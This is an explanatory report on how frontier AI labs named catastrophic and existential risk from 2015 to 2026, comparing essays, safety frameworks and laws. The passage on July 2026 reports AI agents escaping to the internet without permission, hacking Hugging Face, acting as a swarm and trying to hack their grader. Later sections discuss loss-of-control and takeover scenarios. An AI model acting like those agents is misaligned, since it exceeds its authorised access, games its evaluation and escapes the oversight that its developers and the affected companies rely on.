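# How Frontier AI Labs Name Catastrophic Risk, 2015 to 2026, and Whether Their Words Predict Their Conduct

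## Which words and which documents are at issue?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is no fixed cutoff, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. These labs have long warned that their technology could do enormous harm, which they have called human extinction, existential risk, catastrophic risk, severe harm or loss of control. The terms vary by year, by company, and sometimes between two documents that one company has in force at the same time. A company may adopt a new term because its beliefs or plans have changed, or because of a new law or a different readership.

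### The companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and it now makes ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work, benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging its Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it bought in 2014.

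This report includes three other companies for contrast. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models, which anyone could download. Elon Musk started xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2023. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and also develops its own models.

### Words for the size of a harm

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition, a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanence matters as much as scale. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as an "endurable" disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of an existential risk.

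Extinction is therefore only one of the four kinds of existential catastrophe that Bostrom (2013) distinguishes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but stagnate permanently, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers. It may reach the height of its technological powers in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach that height in good order and then ruin its prospects. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too soon, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down.

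A thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, explains why some people insist on a separate word for existential risk. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilization might still have most of its history ahead. Calling a risk existential therefore makes a claim about humanity's whole future, which a death toll can't express. A company that replaces "existential" with "catastrophic" leaves that claim out, even if it has the same events in mind.

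Catastrophic risk has no standard definition, and the numbers vary widely between documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines it as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. This includes, "but is not limited to, existential risk". Several later documents use the term "severe harm" instead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

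A few examples show how the terms overlap. An engineered pandemic that kills a million people is catastrophic but not existential, because humanity recovers. (The Spanish flu killed tens of millions, and Bostrom points out that it is barely visible on a graph of world population.) A pandemic that kills everyone is both catastrophic and existential, and it is also an extinction event. An AI system that permanently seized power and shut people out of every decision about their future might cause an existential catastrophe without extinction.

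A definition that counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses could miss the last case if the seizure were bloodless and the economy kept running. OpenAI's 2023 wording covers such a seizure because it explicitly includes existential risk. The 2025 wording covers it only if the seizure also causes one of those harms, as it very likely would in practice.

Systemic risk, a term from European law, matches catastrophic risk less closely because it need not involve deaths. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the European market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The examples in *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include major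 accidents, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

Outside the law, the same phrase has another meaning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic" for risks that arise as AI changes behavior, organizations and society. Its examples include effects on the labor market. The report is a review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park.

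### Words for how control fails

"Misalignment" names a cause and "loss of control" names an event, but neither term specifies how severe the harm is. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Misalignment can be trivial. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

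The same source defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It lists three conditions: the systems must have abilities that could defeat human oversight, they must tend to use those abilities that way, and people must deploy them with enough access to do harm. Misalignment is the most discussed source of the harmful tendency, though a person could also direct a system to undermine control. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

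OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It counts any inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including conduct by the model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A model that evaded its developer's restrictions and stole money would qualify, even if engineers shut it down an hour later. A lab could therefore write "loss of control" more often while describing smaller events.

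Labs also use different names for similar worries. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' frameworks. In that comparison, Google DeepMind lists "misalignment" among the dangers it covers, xAI lists "loss of control", Microsoft "advanced autonomy" and OpenAI "AI self-improvement". Meta lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Searching for any one of the first four terms would miss the other three, but they are not synonyms. Self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, might lead to people losing control, but it could also go well.

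### The documents

The labs use these words in six main kinds of document, which have different readers and different consequences if a statement turns out to be false.

| Document | Main readers | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Staff, recruits, the public | Little on a website, more in a company's charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations: their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but outsiders generally cannot sue over it. |
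| Executive's essay | The public, policymakers, other researchers | Very little. The writer can speculate and speak personally. |
| Safety framework | Governments, researchers, customers, the lab's own staff | Voluntary at first; California law now requires one of large developers. |
| System card (or model card) | Researchers, customers, journalists | Voluntary at first; California now requires much of its content when a developer releases a frontier model. |
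| Policy submission | Officials and legislators | It commits the company to nothing. Lying to a US agency about facts can be a crime, but forecasts and proposals leave wide latitude. |
| Securities filing | Investors and the financial regulator | Heavy. Investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions, so companies list possible harms at length. |

Safety frameworks matter most for the history of the vocabulary because they tie words to procedures. In a framework, a company sets a capability threshold, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. The company tests its models against that threshold, and if a model crosses it, adds safeguards or holds the model back. According to METR, which introduced the idea, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in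 Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by December 2025.

California's Senate Bill 53 then required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the passage METR reproduces. A sentence that a company could once have dropped at will may now be legally binding, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to choose its wording carefully.

A system card describes one model's abilities, the tests the lab ran on it and the risks the lab found. The lab decides most of what the card includes, and Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. So a card is good evidence of how a lab chose to describe a danger, but weaker evidence of the danger itself.

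These differences make some comparisons misleading. For example, an executive might write in a 2023 essay that AI could end the human species, while the same company's 2025 framework refers only to severe harm. The company may have become less afraid, but the two texts would probably differ even if both had appeared in the same week, because an essayist argues about where the world is heading, while the staff who write a framework need something they can test. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if, among other conditions, it can trace a plausible path from that capability to severe harm and can build tests that measure it. A framework therefore describes risks such as a model helping a beginner grow a pathogen, which a lab can test for, rather than extinction, which it can't.

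OpenAI's 2026 documents show that one company's terms can vary with a document's purpose. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European law, uses "systemic" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic ones. Its Preparedness Framework remained in force, and OpenAI (2026) calls it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone who read the newer framework as a successor to the older one would mistake a difference in purpose for a change in the company's views.

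It is safer to compare successive versions of one company's document and to give each version's date. New versions appear often. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too.

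### Four kinds of change

Labs sometimes drop a term from later documents. OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk mentioned existential risk, but its 2025 definition of severe harm does not. A topic can also disappear from one document and return in another under a different name. OpenAI tracked "persuasion" as a risk category in 2023 and had no such category in its 2025 framework, but its 2026 governance framework covers "harmful manipulation".

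Sometimes another term replaces "catastrophic risk". OpenAI's 2023 framework uses the phrase from its first sentence, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of the revision, describes a method for "measuring and protecting against severe harm". The revised framework still uses "catastrophe" in its explanation of the highest cybersecurity threshold.

A lab may use the same term in two documents but define it differently. OpenAI uses "severe harm" in both its 2025 framework and its 2026 governance framework, but the later document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths, while the earlier one starts at thousands. Both frameworks were in force in mid-2026, so the term had two meanings at once, and OpenAI had not necessarily abandoned the first.

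A lab can also keep a word and its meaning but change the promise attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy, much as before, as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the earlier policy as containing a commitment to pause. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, and reports that version 3.0 no longer has it. Someone who only counted the word "catastrophic" could miss this major revision.

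An edit that combines several of these changes is easy to misread. OpenAI's 2023 rule applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, while "High" in its 2025 framework describes what a model can do before safeguards are considered. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". But a very capable model with strong safeguards could have passed under either rule. Whether the promise became weaker depends on whether the 2025 requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is less strict than the 2023 requirement that they lower the score to medium.

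## When have the labs spoken of extinction and existential risk?

The heads of the leading labs have discussed the end of humanity since before some of those labs existed, mainly in essays, speeches and open letters. They did so most openly in 2023. OpenAI and Sam Altman then used "extinction" and "existential" less often in what they published, although researchers at Google DeepMind and employees of several labs kept using them. The warnings grew louder again in 2026, but mostly in different words.

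### From Altman's blog to OpenAI's Charter

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. At the time he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone in the way such a machine could.

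Altman described how a machine could wipe people out without malice while pursuing some goal, because most goals can make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing one's hands, when people bear the bacteria no ill will and just want them out of the way. He also called "recursive self-improvement" a powerful force that made the timing very hard to predict, because progress could look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical".

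The essay is about literal extinction, but it uses neither the word "extinction" nor "existential". Searching for those two words would therefore give too late a date for when the labs' founders began to worry.

Altman proposed remedies in the second part. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts*, a post on the website LessWrong, reproduces both parts. He wanted governments to regulate the technology, and his suggestions included requiring people to approve each new round of self-improvement and having outside parties review code. Very similar proposals were made again in 2026.

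Altman could also be flippant about the subject. In a conference interview that year, he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he also said he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president. Spoken remarks like the first are hard to weigh because nobody can tell how much of them is a joke.

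OpenAI itself was more restrained from the start. In its launch announcement of December 2015, it wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly". The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in its Charter of April 2018, a short statement of principles. There, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power" and worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

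Yet the Charter contains one of the most demanding promises any lab has made. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Mild language can therefore accompany a strong commitment. The Charter also shows that OpenAI's official language was already calmer than Altman's own in 2018, so a similar gap in later years doesn't by itself indicate a retreat.

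### The peak of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". Soon afterwards, and within months of the release, OpenAI's leaders were using the word "existential" on the company's website.

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and Beyond" under Altman's name in February. He wrote that some people in the field considered the risks fictitious and that OpenAI would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". This was a working assumption, and he neither gave a probability nor asserted that the risks were existential. The sentence is more useful than the 2015 essay for judging the company because it concerns how OpenAI would behave.

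Anthropic instead used the word "catastrophic" in "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March, to describe what could result if competition led companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems. It wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Its scenarios ranged from optimistic ones, in which existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe, to pessimistic ones, in which people cannot control a system more capable than themselves and nobody should build it. In the pessimistic case, Anthropic said, its task would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm.

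The pessimistic scenarios in "Core Views" are as grave as anything Altman had written, even though "catastrophic" is the weaker term by Bostrom's definitions. "Core Views" also carries no single executive's name, unlike OpenAI's essay from the month before. These differences make it risky to rank the two companies' fears by the adjectives they chose.

In May, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published "Governance of superintelligence" on the company's website. "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive," they wrote. They proposed an international body for the most powerful AI projects, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

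The three founders wrote that the proposed agency should concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They thought the risks of the systems then on the market were comparable to those of other internet technologies. In the essay, "existential" therefore applied to future systems, and the founders did not want the agency to burden the products OpenAI was already selling.

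The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known statement of the period, a single sentence, on May 30, 2023. The signatories agreed that the world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed. So did Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder who in 2011 had named AI his number one risk for the century. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, headed the list of signatories. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, wrote that even business leaders at the front of the AI boom were warning about existential risk.

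The signatories compared priorities, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one percent could have signed as readily as someone who put it at fifty. Bove's headline made this sound like an estimate of the risk's size by saying that AI posed a risk "on par with" pandemics and nuclear warfare. The statement also doesn't say how extinction would happen or what anyone should do to prevent it, which helps explain how rival chief executives and academic critics of the industry could agree on it. They signed as individuals, with their job titles next to their names, and no company took on an obligation.

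In July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and wrote that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction". By the middle of that year, both "extinction" and "existential" had appeared on OpenAI's website, and the heads of three rival labs had signed a statement that used "extinction".

### Did the words disappear in 2024 and 2025?

A common account of the next two years is that the labs stopped talking about extinction once they had products to sell and governments to win over. Altman's essays fit this account best. In "The Intelligence Age", posted on his own site in September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. He acknowledged that the story would not be entirely positive, but the harm he discussed most concretely was disruption to the labor market, whereas his 2015 blog had warned of a threat to human existence.

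Altman followed it in June 2025 with "The Gentle Singularity", which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which Altman called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In 2015 he had treated the same process as a reason for fear. He now mentioned "serious safety issues" and named alignment as the first problem to solve, but most of the essay was about how well things were going.

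OpenAI's official explanation of its approach also changed. In "How we think about safety and alignment", from March 2025, the company wrote that it had once pictured artificial general intelligence as a single moment when AI would suddenly become able to transform the world, but now saw the first such system as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Under the earlier view, a lab might get only one chance to avoid disaster, so a company that sincerely came to believe it could learn from each release would have less reason to write about extinction.

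In October 2024 Amodei published a hopeful essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace if people managed the risks. He was still concerned about those risks. He explained in the essay that he normally concentrated on them because they were what stood between humanity and a good future, and in September 2025 he told a conference audience that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

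Employees kept using the word "extinction" in public. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff, most of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The dangers they listed included a loss of control over AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". They noted that the companies had acknowledged such risks, and asked for protection for staff who raised concerns. The letter can't count as a statement by the labs.

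Google DeepMind researchers were still writing about existential risk in April 2025, nearly two years after the extinction statement. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a long paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, addresses severe harms, which it defines as those large enough to significantly damage humanity. It gives existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as a clear example. It says that society, rather than a company alone, should decide exactly which harms count as severe.

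OpenAI adopted "severe harm" in its own safety framework the same month and dropped its earlier mention of existential risk. In the DeepMind paper, the term explicitly includes existential risk, so a lab's adoption of "severe harm" is poor evidence that it has stopped thinking about the worst case.

OpenAI returned to the subject in November 2025 with "AI progress and recommendations", published without a named author. It wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without a robust way to align and control them, and described the risks of such systems as "potentially catastrophic", a weaker term than the "existential" of 2023. But it also raised the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems capable of recursive self-improvement came closer, which it had not done so directly in its two essays from early 2023. In a December post, according to Axios'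 *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI called recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers did not share what they learned about it.

So the industry as a whole did not stop using these words. But between 2023 and 2025, Altman and OpenAI largely moved from "existential" to "catastrophic" or "serious", at least in their prominent essays. A dozen well-known texts are enough to show this shift, but measuring how often the labs used each word across everything they published requires a systematic count.

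### January to July 2026

Amodei began 2026 with a warning of nearly 20,000 words, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological youth without destroying itself. Amodei believed humanity was now entering such a period, and was unsure whether its institutions were mature enough for it. He judged the world to be "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", a line quoted in The Irish Times' *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

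Amodei also distanced himself from what he called doomerism, and he did not yet want to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, recalls that Amodei had described AI as an existential risk in January but considered a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would press on if democracies held back. Someone who holds that view would respond to existential danger with better safeguards and tighter export controls rather than a pause.

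On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for its in-house institute on how far AI had taken over the work of developing AI. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark cautioned that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

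They sketched three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they thought unlikely. AI might do most of the development work while people still chose the direction, which seemed most likely to them. Or AI systems might become able to build their own successors without people. In that case, small flaws in today's models could compound over generations "until we lose control of them". Models might also turn out to be aligned well enough to solve the problem themselves, or wise enough to halt.

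The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the report. It names an event, loss of control, but leaves open what would follow. It makes a similarly guarded proposal, to create the option to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and predicts that Anthropic would use that option if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It argues that a pause by one lab alone would merely change which lab was in front.

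Some of the coverage overstated what Anthropic had said. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to go public. Scientific American instead quoted the company's sentence about the option of a pause. A historian relying on Nolan's article would date Anthropic's call for a slowdown three months too early.

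*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, compared the June report with the company's disputes with the US government. Around the same time, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. CFR considered the report arguably the more important development. Amodei also published *Policy on the AI Exponential* that month, an essay about how slowly political institutions move compared with AI. In it, he wrote of cyberattacks, biological weapons and "AI autonomy".

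In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to Amodei's later summary, the agents worked as a group, sacrificed individual members for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic and others disclosed similar but less severe incidents of their own.

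The intrusion was an actual case of capable systems acting together against their developer's wishes, which the labs did not have in 2015 or 2023. It meant that "loss of control" had happened, at least in the broad sense of OpenAI's governance framework, which covers any inability to reliably direct a model. It was not evidence that such systems could kill everyone.

### September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) on the company's website. In it, he recalled a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He and a colleague wondered how to alert people to what that meant. One section is titled "Pacing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to the summary in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki expected recursive self-improvement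 within a few years, thought no one was ready for it, and wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary but could not solve the problem alone.

That same week, OpenAI reported rapid progress towards what he feared. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, noted the company's estimate that AI agents now did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. The warning and the progress report could both be accurate.

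Two days after Pachocki's essay, news broke that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was leaving the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay*, relays a Wall Street Journal report in which Coxon estimated that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, quotes Coxon as saying that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Trent also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put his own estimate above 10 percent within ten years.

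Both statements again used the language of 2023, or plainer language. As in 2024, they came from staff and former staff speaking for themselves. Hubinger's reply is more significant in one respect, because he still worked at Anthropic and had no departure to justify.

In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet by infecting computers and linking them into a network under its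 control.

Amodei used neither "extinction" nor "existential" in giving these reasons. He put the possible damage from an internet takeover at hundreds of billions of dollars, which happens to match the financial threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework but is far short of the end of humanity. He added that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. Franzen (2026) put the forecast in the headline, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, where a vaguer warning about humanity's future might not have appeared.

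His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the lab follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because certain kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.
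- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Amodei modeled the embedded evaluators on the supervisors who work inside some banks. He presented them as the key to the rest, because nobody can trust a promise to go slower without a way to check it. By pacing, he meant taking enough time to align and safeguard models and to have outsiders confirm the result. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

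He also explained why he had not supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause. He said earlier models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so there was little to learn from them about alignment. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models showed what could go wrong, and that an extra year or two of research on them might greatly reduce the danger.

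This argument about research is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the case for slowing down in 2023. A pause might have given governments and courts more time as well as researchers, and Amodei himself lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing now.

Altman replied on X the same day, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He added that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. A day later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he said the shift towards safety would have a cost, but a worthwhile one. Trent reports that Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed within hours of the essay's publication.

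The UN Security Council discussed the matter on September 23, at a meeting France convened. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three leading AI companies spoke.

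Altman told the Council that the two main dangers he saw were losing control of the future to AI and concentrating power in too few hands. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that the models would stay under human control. He said OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again.

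Taken literally, this standard is stricter than OpenAI's own safety framework, under which safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk but may leave some of it in place. Altman called the risk catastrophic, but a permanent loss of control over the future would be existential in Bostrom's sense.

Amodei came closest to the language of 2023. He said AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, and promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as needed to ensure each release was safe. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models since first calling for pacing, though neither had promised to stop releasing them.

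### New words, and what set them off

Most of the labs' warnings in 2026 used three expressions, not all of them new. Altman had written about one of them, recursive self-improvement, in 2015, when it was speculation about distant machines. By 2026 the term referred to something labs could partly measure, for instance by the share of code their models wrote. But it describes a process that may end well, so someone who hears that AI is building AI has to infer the danger, whereas the word "extinction" makes it explicit.

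"Swarm" described what had happened in July and what Amodei feared would happen next. It shifted the debate from hypothetical superintelligence to many ordinary agents working together. "Pacing", a gentler word than "pause" or "stop", described a remedy. Much like the single sentence of 2023, it left room for people who disagreed about how bad things could get, because they only needed to agree that the labs were going too fast.

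The July intrusion can't have produced this vocabulary, because OpenAI had raised the possibility of a slowdown in November 2025 and Anthropic had warned about recursive self-improvement and loss of control in June 2026. But the demand for a slowdown grew stronger after July. In June, Anthropic wanted an option to slow down, provided others did the same. In September, its chief executive said that the industry must slow down, and took the first step without waiting for others.

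Amodei named the intrusion as one of his two reasons. People don't always report their motives accurately, but his essay supports his account, because he extrapolated its forecast of an internet takeover from that incident. The evidence that Coxon's resignation influenced him is much weaker. The news broke four days before the essay, and Puel presents the essay as following a week of warnings about extinction from Anthropic's staff. But Amodei did not list those warnings among his reasons, and he had probably begun a long essay with a three-part plan before they came. Pachocki's essay preceded them.

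### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

What the other three companies, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, have said depends largely on who was speaking. Musk called AI probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In 2023 he signed the letter that asked for a six-month pause, and he founded xAI a few months later. Meta's leaders mostly rejected the idea of existential risk from AI. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed it in 2024 as "complete B.S.", while Mark Zuckerberg wrote more cautiously in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, both signed the extinction statement. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay within limits and not be highly autonomous.

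## How do safety frameworks and laws define catastrophic risk?

Safety frameworks and laws that define catastrophic risk have to specify how much harm counts, how far an AI model must be the cause, and which dangers are covered. The heads of three rival labs could sign a sentence about extinction in 2023 without agreeing on how much lesser harm would be a catastrophe. The definitions in frameworks and laws differ widely. California's law sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while Anthropic's current policy gives "existential threats" as its first example of the same term.

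### Anthropic: figures, then none

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The devastation had to be "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it".

These are two separate conditions. If a terrorist group without a trained biologist followed a model's instructions and released a deadly pathogen, the attack would meet both, because the model's help led directly to it and the group could not have managed alone. The attack would fail the second condition if the model had only repeated a manual that anyone could find with a search engine. An economic depression that followed mass unemployment would fail the first, because a footnote excludes "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect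 role". Anthropic's announcement of the policy (2023) used a shorter definition that left out the second condition.

Anthropic added in the footnote that "the long tail of catastrophes could be significantly worse" than its figures. The definition therefore included extinction, although Anthropic did not name it there. The policy covered catastrophes from misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and from "autonomy and replication", in which a model spreads and acts against the intentions of its designers or users.

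Version 2.0, from October 2024, still addresses catastrophic harm but no longer defines it, and the glossary has no entry for "catastrophic". The policy relies instead on capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Another covers models that could automate AI research.

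Anthropic listed cyberattacks for further study. It changed autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it concluded that the abilities it first worried about did not require stronger safeguards. It also recognized the risks of highly persuasive models but considered them too poorly understood to include.

According to its version history, Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold in March 2025, for models that could substantially help state programs, and split the research threshold in two. The glossary Anthropic published with version 2.2 that May still did not define "catastrophic".

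Anthropic restored a definition in version 3.0, in February 2026, but without figures. It used "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and said it was using the term "in its plain meaning" and not adopting any legal definition. The wording is the same in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026. Anthropic added the word "existential" ten months after OpenAI removed it from its own definition. This was Anthropic's gravest definition, and in the same revision Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

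The ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" is not very precise. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic called COVID-19 a past catastrophe. The pandemic killed millions but did not threaten humanity's survival. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was then damage "far beyond" such catastrophes. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, and in version 3.4 it covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The revision lowered the amount of harm required but described the necessary ability more specifically. The model must be able to substitute for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds, so that a well-funded team could do without one.

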